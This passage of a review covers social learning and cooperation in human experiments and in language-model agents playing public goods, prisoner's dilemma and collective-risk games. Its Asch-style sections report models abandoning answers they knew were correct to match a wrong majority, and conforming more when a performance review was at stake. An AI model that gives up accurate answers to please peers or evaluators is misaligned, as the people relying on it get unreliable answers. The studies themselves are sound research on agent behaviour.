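Other experiments found a stronger preference for copying successful people. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, ran public goods games in which players could contribute up to 20 units. Information about others never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when players could see how successful people behaved, because successful people contributed less and players preferred to copy them. In every version that provided information, the median contribution fell below 3 units by the last round. It reached zero in five of the eight versions that tested social learning, each with 24 participants.

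In *A preference to learn from successful rather than common behaviours*, Burton-Chellew and D'Amico (2021) tested 489 people, who mainly wanted to learn from successful behaviour. Cooperation suffered even when participants could see others cooperating at a steady, high level, which conformists would have copied. In the online experiment in *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, contributions also fitted payoff-biased imitation better than conformity or copying prestigious people.

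These findings seem to conflict with the count of 69 people who watched choices and 23 who watched success. Part of the difference may be because the same number of pieces of information covered either all four choices or only two people's choices and earnings. Random noise in the payoffs also made a single round's earnings a poor guide to which choice was better. In addition, the 69 people wanted to see common behaviour but did not necessarily copy it.

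Combining everyone's data can also hide differences between people. Shakti Lamba's 2014 study of 14 Indian villages found support for neither conformity nor success-based learning in a social dilemma. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that the analysis assumed everyone learned in the same way, so it could have missed a mixture of conformists and success-based learners.

Cooperation can also decline without any copying. Most public goods experiments show players both what others did and what they earned themselves, so a player who stops contributing may be reacting to free riders or may have learned that contributing costs money. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 people and concluded that learning from one's own payoffs mattered more.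 In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games. A fall in contributions is weak evidence for payoff-biased imitation unless the experiment also shows that people copied someone.

### More than a thousand people on two networks

As of 2012, the largest test of network reciprocity in people found that they cooperated conditionally instead of following either copying rule. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. They placed 625 on a square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on a scale-free network, where each person had between 2 and 16.

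In each round, a student chose one of two colours, which stood for cooperating and defecting, and played that choice against every neighbour. Two cooperators earned 7 each. A defector earned 10 against a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. The screen then showed each neighbour's choice and earnings, adjusted for the number of neighbours. Students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then played 59 more in which the software reshuffled the neighbours every round.

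On the scale that Szolnoki and Perc use, the temptation is 10 divided by 7, or about 1.43. At that temptation in their model, cooperation dies out among payoff-seekers on a grid, but a population with enough conformists can become almost fully cooperative. The students matched neither outcome, as cooperation on both networks began around 60%, quickly fell to about 40%, and then drifted down to about 30%. But simulated populations can take much longer than 51 rounds to settle, so the students' individual choices are better evidence about their rule than these overall levels.

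Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the payoff differences shown on a student's screen did not predict the student's next choice. Neighbours' choices did, but their effect depended on the student's own previous choice. The table gives the probability of cooperating, estimated from straight lines fitted to the data.

| Network and student's last choice | No neighbours cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
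|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Scale-free, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Scale-free, defected | 31% | 28% |

The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. It differs greatly from conformist copying, under which a defector with only cooperating neighbours would always switch to cooperating. On the lattice, a defecting student with only cooperating neighbours went on to cooperate only about 20% of the time, less often than one whose neighbours had all defected.

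Part of the gap between students who had cooperated and those who had defected may reflect stable differences between people, since someone who usually cooperates will often do so twice in a row. To check the effect of neighbours, the researchers randomly reassigned students' sequences of choices to other places in the network a million times. The gap remained but the dependence on neighbours disappeared, so differences in how often individual students cooperated do not explain that dependence. When a student took longer than 20 seconds, the software chose for them, usually repeating their previous choice. It made about 10% of all choices, which slightly exaggerated the influence of a student's last choice.

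The fitted lines also show how conditional cooperation differs from conformity over time. Let p be the share of cooperators, and suppose that everyone's neighbours cooperate at that rate. On the lattice, the share in the next round is

p' = p(0.457 + 0.122p) + (1−p)(0.350 − 0.149p)

A population that starts at 60% cooperation falls to 42% after one round and 38% after two, then settles at about 37%. It settles there from any starting share, so there is no tipping point. Even if everyone cooperated, only 58% would do so in the next round. The formula leaves out the slow decline that followed in the experiment. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute that decline to conditional cooperators who gradually became defectors.

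Cooperation did not differ detectably between the two networks. Payoff-biased imitation may also produce this result, because the earnings shown on screen were adjusted in a way that removed the hubs' advantage. If students had copied neighbours with high total earnings instead, hubs should have spread cooperation on the scale-free network. The stronger evidence against payoff-biased imitation is that visible payoff differences did not predict what students did.

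Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did not count how many students followed each strategy. A few students cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, a sizable group in fewer than 20%, and most somewhere in between. Imitation explains choices better in other experiments. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which imitation could account for about 62% of choices.

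### Nine language models on the same networks

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, replaced the students with language models. They kept the original networks, payoffs, number of rounds and sequence of reshuffled neighbours. After an opening explanation, each agent's prompt listed the agent's own last choice and earnings, and every neighbour's last choice and adjusted earnings. The agent returned a colour and its reasons.

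Some conditions differed between the agents and the students. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own earnings, which the students' instructions did not do. It described only the previous round, while the students could remember earlier ones. It also falsely told the agents that their neighbours were human, which the researchers say substantially affected the agents' behaviour.

The nine open-weight models cooperated at markedly different rates on the lattice, and Qwen3 32B cooperated the most. Versions of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment also behaved differently from the originals. The choice of model can therefore change a simulation's result even when the game, network and prompt stay the same.

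Llama 4 came closest to the students' average on the lattice, so the researchers used it for the remaining comparisons. A match on the lattice is therefore weaker evidence than a match in the other conditions. The table gives the average share of rounds in which an agent cooperated, with the standard deviation between agents in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
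| Scale-free, same neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Scale-free, reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Average cooperation was fairly close in the two populations. In both, cooperation declined early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference when neighbours were fixed. Judged only by average cooperation over time, Llama 4 appears to play much as people do.

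However, cooperation rates varied far less among the agents than among the students. If identical agents each had a 29.1% chance of cooperating in each of 51 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.064. Llama 4's standard deviation on the lattice was barely larger, at 0.069, whereas the students' was 0.170, which reflects real differences between people. The researchers also simulated agents that all cooperated at random with the students' average probability. In at least two of the four conditions, the distribution of cooperation among these simulated agents was closer to the students' than Llama 4's was. Varying the models' randomness settings or giving them personas did not change this pattern, and Qwen3 32B also produced too little variation.

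Llama 4 and the students also responded differently to their neighbours. On the lattice, their probabilities of cooperating typically differed by about 40 percentage points after cooperating in the previous round and by about 24 points after defecting. Llama 4's response to its neighbours' behaviour was often steeper than the students' and was nonlinear.

Llama 4's slope was also inverted after a defection on the lattice. Students who had defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did, so Llama 4 presumably became more likely to. Such an agent would help to restore cooperation in a mostly cooperative neighbourhood, where a student who had defected would tend to keep exploiting the neighbours.

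Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to narrow these gaps by making 20% of the agents choose at random, since some students may have played that way. With fixed neighbours, the rises and falls in cooperation then matched the students' more closely. On the lattice, the difference after cooperation shrank from about 40 points to 26, which is still large, so random behaviour alone does not explain how the students' responses differed from Llama 4's.

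Llama 4 dates from 2025, so newer models may respond differently. The prompts always showed choices and earnings together, and the analysis related the agents' behaviour only to their neighbours' choices. It therefore does not show how much Llama 4 responded to its neighbours' earnings.

### Language models with fixed partners

Huynh and colleagues tested newer models with a method that gives clearer evidence of how agents respond to others. In their collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units (20 per player if shared equally), everyone may lose what they have left.

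In the original experiment, which had the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk of loss was 90%, and in none when it was 10%. The language models differed from people even on average, since four of the five paid close to an equal share at every risk above zero.

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models responded to others by placing each one with five programmed partners, without telling it that the partners were programmed. The table gives the average total that each model paid over ten rounds. For comparison, the last row shows an agent that pays 2 in the first round and then copies what all its partners did in the previous round.

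| Agent | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |
| Agent that copies the majority | 2 | 38 |

The models changed their behaviour in response to others, but none came close to copying the majority. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments across games, while risk explained at most 5%. Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3 paid less with generous partners than with partners who paid nothing, which is the opposite of both conformity and conditional cooperation.

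The models also failed to maximise their payoffs. With either type of partner, an agent that knew what the others would do would pay nothing, because its payments wouldn't change whether the group reached the target. No model did this consistently. The models made the best possible sequence of payments in only 186 of 1,000 games with programmed partners, and in all of those, paying an equal share was the best strategy.

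An agent might pay at first because it doesn't yet know how its partners will behave, so payments made after the outcome is certain are more informative. Claude Haiku and Gemini nearly stopped paying at that point, which suggests that they responded to whether money could still help. Qwen3 and Grok still paid between 8 and 16 units that could not affect the outcome. Poor arithmetic may explain some of these payments, since the prompt listed past payments but not the total.

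Such habits can make a group fail when different models play together. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3 often contributed nothing in the last round even when the group needed its contribution, and the Gemini agents had given exactly equal shares, which left no reserve to make up the difference.

Huynh and colleagues also used the payoffs from mixed groups to simulate populations in which agents switch between models using the Fermi rule. When the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3, because an agent that contributes less than the rest of its group never earns less than the others. At a risk of 90%, groups in this simulation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.

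In a population of 30 that formed random groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Models that contributed little still earned more than others in their own group, but the low earnings of groups that failed now made them less likely to be imitated. This change appeared in populations as small as seven or eight. Payoff-biased imitation can thus support cooperation among models that do not themselves copy success, if payoffs are compared across groups.

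### Why similar averages are not enough

Populations with very different rules can have the same average level of cooperation. Under the rule fitted to students on the lattice, cooperation settles at about 37%. Agents that ignore everyone else and cooperate at random 37% of the time have the same average. So does a collection of conformist populations if 37% of the populations reach full cooperation and the rest reach full defection.

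If an intervention then makes everyone cooperate for one round, cooperation under the students' rule falls to 58% in the next round and 42% in the one after. The random agents return to 37% immediately. The conformists continue to cooperate, because cooperation is now the majority behaviour in every population. Knowing only the average is therefore not enough to predict whether the intervention's effect would last.

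The results about tipping shares, smooth borders and conforming hubs all depend on how an agent responds to its neighbours. To apply them to language models, researchers would need to vary neighbours' choices and earnings separately in a social dilemma and measure how the models' choices change. Judgement tasks would not be enough, because a model that follows the majority in them may not do so when cooperation reduces its payoff.

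## How strongly language models follow a majority

When nothing is at stake, several language models follow the majority strongly enough to count as conformist in the strict sense. Other experiments found weaker conformity when a model had a reason to prefer another answer or when following others had a downside.

### The majority force

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025, first posted in 2024) used two arbitrary letters as opinions. Half the agents in a group started with each letter. At every step, the software picked one agent at random and gave it a list of all the others, with the letter each supported. In the prompt, the researchers called the others the agent's friends and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents did not see their own earlier opinion, and the researchers kept swapping the letters to cancel any preference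 for one of them.

For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing an opinion closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the opinion's lead, its share minus the other opinion's share, so a 60–40 majority has a lead of 0.2. The majority force β measures how steeply the choice follows the majority.

| Majority force (β) | Follows a 60% majority | Follows an 80% majority | Follows a unanimous group |
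|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 | 83% | 99% | 99.97% |

To compare this with conformist copying, let p be the opinion's share, so that m = 2p − 1. Since tanh x is close to x when x is small, the curve near an even split is approximately

P ≈ ½ + β(p − ½)

The slope at an even split is therefore β. Under unbiased copying, P equals p and the slope is 1, so a model is conformist in the strict sense at an even split only if β exceeds 1. A model with a β of 0.5 sides with the majority more often than not, but a population of such agents still drifts back towards an even split.

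The copying rules from earlier sections fit on the same scale. The three-agent rule, the anthropologists' standard, has a slope of 1 + D/2 at an even split, which corresponds to a β of 1.5 at full strength. The conformists that Szolnoki and Perc placed on a grid follow the curve above exactly, with β equal to the number of neighbours divided by 4K. With four neighbours and K at 0.1, β is 10. Near an even split, a language model with a β of 2 is therefore more conformist than the three-agent rule, but much less conformist than Szolnoki and Perc's agents, which smoothed the borders between cooperators and defectors.

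The curve also differs from the three-agent rule near unanimity. When β is 2, an agent picks the other opinion 1.8% of the time even if everyone else agrees. The population therefore settles at about 98% agreement and returns there after each disturbance, while three-agent copiers would reach unanimity and stay there.

### Why large groups stop agreeing

De Marzo and colleagues studied when a group reaches complete agreement, for which a β above 1 is not enough. In a unanimous group, each agent that updates deviates with a probability of about exp(−2β). If all N agents update once, the expected number of deviations is N·exp(−2β), which is below one only if β is larger than ½ ln N. A group of 50 needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. Below that level, the group reaches complete agreement only by rare chance, and the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with group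 size.

In 20 simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement every time, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, although the required β rises with group size. The two values are equal at a critical size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the critical sizes are weak evidence about current systems.

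De Marzo and colleagues attributed the decline of β to the social wording of the prompt, rather than to models losing track of the majority in a long list. When they asked models to name the more frequent letter in a sequence, accuracy did not fall much with length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow the majority in a group of 20, named the right letter in 80% of sequences of 501 letters with splits between 40–60 and 60–40. GPT-4o was right in 76%.

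Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gave the same prompt to six models and reached a different conclusion. All six followed a 75–25 majority every time, regardless of the list's length. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B followed weak majorities less reliably as the list grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities so reliably that β was too high to measure, and β for DeepSeek's model stayed at about 1.9 for every group size.

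Itkin then added the exact count for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, and the decline disappeared. Adding the counts made no difference to DeepSeek's model, whose β had not declined without them. Itkin concludes that the limit on group size comes from how well a model detects a weak majority in a long list, not from how it responds to that majority.

One of Itkin's own checks complicates this explanation. When the prompt asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse as the list grew. This agrees with the earlier counting test and suggests that GPT-4o can identify the majority in a long list but does not do so reliably when the prompt asks for its opinion. Supplying the count means it no longer has to work out the majority itself. On this reading, both papers are partly right, because the information gets lost between the list and the choice, and the wording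 of the question affects how much is lost.

The critical sizes in the two papers are not comparable because Itkin uses β = 1 as the threshold instead of ½ ln N.

| Model | Size at which β falls below ½ ln N (De Marzo and colleagues) | Size at which β falls below 1 (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 30 (version 3) | about 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
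| DeepSeek | not tested | no limit |

Under the stricter threshold, DeepSeek's constant β of 1.9 would allow complete agreement only in groups of up to about 45, and larger groups would settle at about 97%. The looser threshold is usually the relevant one for cooperation, since 97% cooperation counts as sustained by most standards. Long lists also matter less on a network, where an agent with four neighbours sees a tie, a 75–25 majority or a unanimous group. All six of Itkin's models read such majorities without difficulty.

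The choice of labels could matter more than the length of the list. When the two opinions were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels could not remove the bias, and the curve above no longer fitted. "Cooperate" and "defect" are not neutral words either, and a bias shared by every copy of a model can determine what a population settles on.

### When one answer is correct

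Most tests of conformity in language models are based on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. People judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about 32% of the time. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted this design for 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks covered line lengths, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, then saw the same question with the answers of seven scripted peers. Only the questions it had first answered correctly counted.

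When all seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time, and more often on the tasks they found hardest. Adding one sentence about group membership changed this rate. It rose to 16.7% on average when the prompt put the model and its peers in the same group, and fell to 7.6% when it put the peers in another group. Even an arbitrary division into Group Blue and Group Green produced both effects, including the largest drop, to 4.2%. Labelling the majority as human had no clear effect.

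Such a bias could help keep groups different, because agents would adopt their own group's customs and discount those of others. But when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that reasoning also makes models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

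Soffer and colleagues also replaced some of the wrong peers with allies, who gave the correct answer. Among Asch's human participants, one ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The effect on models depended on their size. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer when they answered without reasoning and nobody had a group label.

| Allies among the seven peers | Share of peers who were wrong | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
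|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 86% | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 71% | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 57% | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 43% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The largest models conformed less with each added ally. The smaller ones changed little until the wrong answer had almost lost its majority. Soffer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the smaller models count which side is larger.

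None of these groups of models was conformist in the strict sense. When six of seven peers gave the wrong answer, an unbiased copier would adopt it 86% of the time, but even the smallest models did so only 29% of the time. Their conformity also didn't change unusually steeply with the size of the majority. As the number of allies rose from two to four, the share of wrong peers fell by 29 percentage points and the smallest models' conformity fell by 22, although averaging over models and tasks may hide steeper responses in some of them. A model that already has a reason to prefer one answer thus needs far more than a bare majority to abandon it. In a social dilemma, that reason could be the higher payoff from defecting.

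Group labels can also reverse an ally's effect. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%, higher than with no ally. If agents responded to cooperators the same way, a lone cooperator from another group could strengthen a group's tendency to defect.

### More peers do not always mean more conformity

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six more recent models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in ten sentences 100 times, which showed how often it used each word on its own. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and later after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

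When the model sometimes used both words on its own, one participant raised its use of the less common word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. When the participants used a word that the model had never used, ten of them produced a shift of 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 points if it was moderately close, and none if it was distant. The shift also varied widely between models. With ten participants and two words that the model used on its own, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

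Conformity generally grew up to five participants and then levelled off, with average changes of less than 3 points between five and ten. In GPT-6 Sol it declined. Because the participants always agreed, the majority's share was 100% throughout and only their number varied. The experiment therefore tests whether only shares matter, as most formulas for conformist copying assume, but it does not measure β. The assumption seems a fair approximation for groups of five or more, but it is less safe for sparse networks, where an agent may have only two or three neighbours.

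The results also suggest that seeing most of their neighbours cooperate might strongly influence models that sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect on their own, since these models resemble the case with two familiar words. It might have little effect on a model that never cooperates on its own.

### Conforming to be right and conforming to fit in

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, following others because they may know better, from normative conformity, following them to gain approval or avoid conflict. The difference matters for cooperation because an agent usually knows the payoffs already, so it can learn little from its neighbours' choices about which action earns more. Informational conformity would therefore give it little reason to cooperate.

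In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative conformity using a vote with no correct answer. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 participants choosing whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave it a private preference for one fruit and said that several other participants preferred the other. They then changed a sentence or two of the prompt at a time and ran each version 120 times.

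| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more (of six) |
|---|---|
| The others will see how the model votes | 4 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 |
| The model will keep working with the same people | 4 |
| The others have seen the room and recorded its colours and lighting | 5 |

The first three changes add no information about the fruit, so informational conformity does not easily explain their effect. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted when its vote became public but conformed much more when a performance review depended on it. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of the changes. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time when its vote was public, so a continuing relationship could not raise its rate.

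Bito and colleagues also compared how two kinds of pressure, making the vote public and giving the others more information, changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The changes were in different directions in the early layers but became similar in the last five. This suggests that the two kinds of conformity may have separate mechanisms, but the evidence comes from one model.

A simpler possible explanation, which the experiment cannot rule out, is that a sentence about a performance review works as an indirect instruction to agree. Under either explanation, the same model might follow a cooperative majority in a team where colleagues can see its choices but ignore one in an anonymous setting, such as the shared online service described at the start.

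### When following others has a price

The models lost nothing by conforming in the opinion task or the sentence task. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) used a task in which conforming meant accepting a lower payoff. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 for social-proof bias, the tendency to treat something as good because other people favour it. The prompt described two invented currencies of equal value and added that people preferred one of them. The model then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units in either currency with equal probability.

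When the fixed sum was also 10 units, following people's preference did not reduce expected winnings, and 37.5% of the simulated agents followed it. When the fixed sum was 5 units, following it halved expected winnings, and the share of agents that did so fell to 17.0%.

Much of this copying was superficial. In a second study, people had chosen 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other, which is no evidence that they preferred that currency, because the first sum is larger. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. They also copied people's reported attitudes to risk just as much when the evidence came from 43 people as when it came from 10,583.

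In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how agents share points with each other when giving points away leaves fewer for themselves, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups distributed points for ten rounds, and each agent then made further decisions alone. In one version, the agent had to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the second, it could also keep points for itself.

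Without any history, the group label alone had a large effect when agents could not keep points. Among the 12 models that clearly responded to the label, members of the agent's own group received a median of about 6 points more than outsiders. The difference shrank to about 2 points when agents could keep points. Any test in which agents give up nothing by following a social cue may therefore overstate how much the cue would influence them when they have something to lose.

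What the agents had observed still influenced them. When Chen wrote histories in which the agent's own group favoured the other side, all 15 OpenAI models did the same. But an agent gives up no extra points by favouring one recipient over another, so this result does not show that agents conform when doing so lowers their own payoff. The number of points they kept is more relevant. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With one, every model except GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 nano kept at most 2.8.

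Past interaction therefore made most models give up more of their own payoff. Conformity is only one possible reason. Each agent's record also listed what it had received and given, so agents may have been returning favours or repeating their own earlier choices. Giving only moves points from one agent to another and does not increase the group's total, so the game is not a social dilemma.

Evidence from a social dilemma is less encouraging. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, three models contributed less when their partners were generous, which is a negative slope on the majority-force scale. However, those partners were already contributing enough to reach the target by themselves.

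### The missing experiment

No known experiment independently varies the size of the majority and the earnings of each side while language models play a social dilemma. In the networked game of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the players' choices determined the earnings, so the earnings were never independent of the majority's size. Qu, Fu and Hu independently varied the peers' consensus and apparent authority, but they used questions with correct answers rather than a social dilemma.

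In a spatial search task described in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents looked for locations with high payoffs and could copy one another. The standard agents copied in 77% of rounds, compared with 54% for people, but how much an agent copied was only weakly related to how much it earned. For two kinds of conventional search algorithm, the correlation between copying and earnings was about 0.9. The language models may therefore have copied positions with little regard to success. This is a weakness in a search task, but it could protect cooperation in a social dilemma, because the most successful neighbour there is often a defector.

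A small extension of the formula shows how strong the majority force would have to be. Let m now be the lead of cooperators over defectors, and suppose that the cost of cooperating reduces the quantity inside tanh by a fixed amount, h:

P(cooperate) = ½[1 + tanh(βm − h)]

When the group is evenly split, there is no majority to follow, and the agent cooperates with probability ½(1 − tanh h). A higher cost lowers this probability. In a large population where every agent sees all the others, cooperation can stay common only if this probability is at least a minimum that depends on β.

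| Majority force (β) | Minimum probability of cooperating at an even split |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (no cost at all) |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.3% |

If β is 2 and the cost lowers the probability of cooperating at an even split to 40%, the tipping share is about 60%, and a population that starts above it settles at about 96% cooperation. With the same cost and a β below about 1.5, cooperation collapses from any starting share. Differences between models that hardly matter in an opinion task could therefore decide the outcome of a dilemma. The calculation assumes that β stays the same when cooperation has a cost, but nobody has measured whether it does.

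## AI populations that copy success or learn from their own payoffs

Several teams have tested AI populations in which the more successful models and strategies spread. In most of these experiments, language models write the strategies and a formula determines which ones are copied. The outcomes differ widely, mainly because agents in some populations play in large anonymous groups, while agents in others can respond to a particular partner.

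### 512 users and their assistants

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games of 20 rounds each. The prompts asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, using four synonyms for each attitude, such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and game, describing each one in words and then translating it into code, for a total of 9,216 strategies. A strategy can respond to how many other players cooperated in earlier rounds, but it can't single out a defector because the players are anonymous.

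Two of the games are the public goods game and the collective-risk game described at the start. In the third, players harvest from a common stock, such as a forest. A restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock, and an intensive player takes the whole share. A full stock grows back completely before the next round if everyone is restrained, but nothing remains to grow back if everyone harvests intensively.

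Every generation, the 512 simulated users played four games each in random groups. They then copied better-earning peers using the Fermi rule described earlier, and those who switched drew a new strategy at random from the matching set. Each user's model also had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random, and so did their attitude. Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

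| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) | Most common set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Common stock | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
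| Common stock | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

If payoffs had no influence on copying, about half of the users would have a collective attitude. In groups of 64, the share fell far below half in every game, and welfare fell with it. The welfare score of 23% in the collective-risk game is no better a result than the 4% in the public goods game. The worst outcome in the collective-risk game is to miss the target by one contributor, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%.

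Copying success also spread the model that was worst for large groups. In separate tests where all players used the same model, groups of selfish GPT strategies came close to the lowest possible welfare in the public goods game, while groups of selfish Gemini strategies cooperated more and still did well. But in a mixed group, players who contribute less earn more than those who contribute more, so users switched from Gemini to GPT.

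### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups benefit from chance differences in who plays with whom. If half of all users are collective, a collective user's three partners in a group of four will all be collective one time in eight. With 63 partners, this almost never happens. Groups made up entirely of collective users earn a lot, so others copy them.

One of their checks suggests that luck is not the main reason. They repeated the simulation with 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky and unlucky groupings. Welfare in small groups fell only from 65% to 63% in the public goods game and from 91% to 90% in the common-stock game, and it should have fallen further if luck were the main reason. Random grouping also gives selfish users the same chance of generous partners as everyone else.

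A better explanation is that a player in a small group bears more of the consequences of its own behaviour. A contributor to the public good gets back much more of its contribution in a group of four than in a group of 64. In the common-stock game, one intensive harvester lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four and by 0.8% in a group of 64.

Reciprocity is also easier in small groups. Dong and colleagues' formula implies that the 20 rounds played here are more than enough for players who match the average contribution to keep defectors out of a group of four, but far too few in a group of 64. The formula applies to a simpler strategy than most of those the models wrote, but it predicts the same contrast between small and large groups.

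Welfare also depends on how strongly users react to differences in earnings. As before, a smaller K means a stronger reaction.

| Game and group size | Welfare at K = 4 | K = 1 | K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Common stock, 4 | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Public goods, 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% |
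| Common stock, 64 | 24% | 15% | 8% |

In most settings, users who gave more attention to success ended up with lower welfare. The exception was the common-stock game in groups of four, where welfare rose to 94% even though the share of collective users fell from 61% to 12%. Gemini's selfish strategies made up 87% of the population at K = 0.25, and in small groups these strategies preserve the stock. Copying success can therefore produce restraint without any prosocial attitude, if restraint benefits the individual.

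The simulated users never copy the majority, so the simulation can't show what conformity would have done. In the single-model tests of the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. If most users began with a collective attitude and copied the majority, the collective share could plausibly stay above that level. This would not be enough in every game, because groups of 64 with only Gemini's collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare in the common-stock game.

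The model also leaves out communication, reputation, brand loyalty and the cost of switching assistants. Willis and colleagues present their results as a warning about where imitation might lead, not a forecast.

### When agents know whom they are dealing with

Reputation matters in the older experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents played 12 rounds of a donation game and never met the same partner twice. Before deciding how much to give, a donor saw what the recipient had last given, what the recipient of that donation had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After each generation, six new agents replaced the lower-earning half and wrote modified versions of the survivors' strategies.

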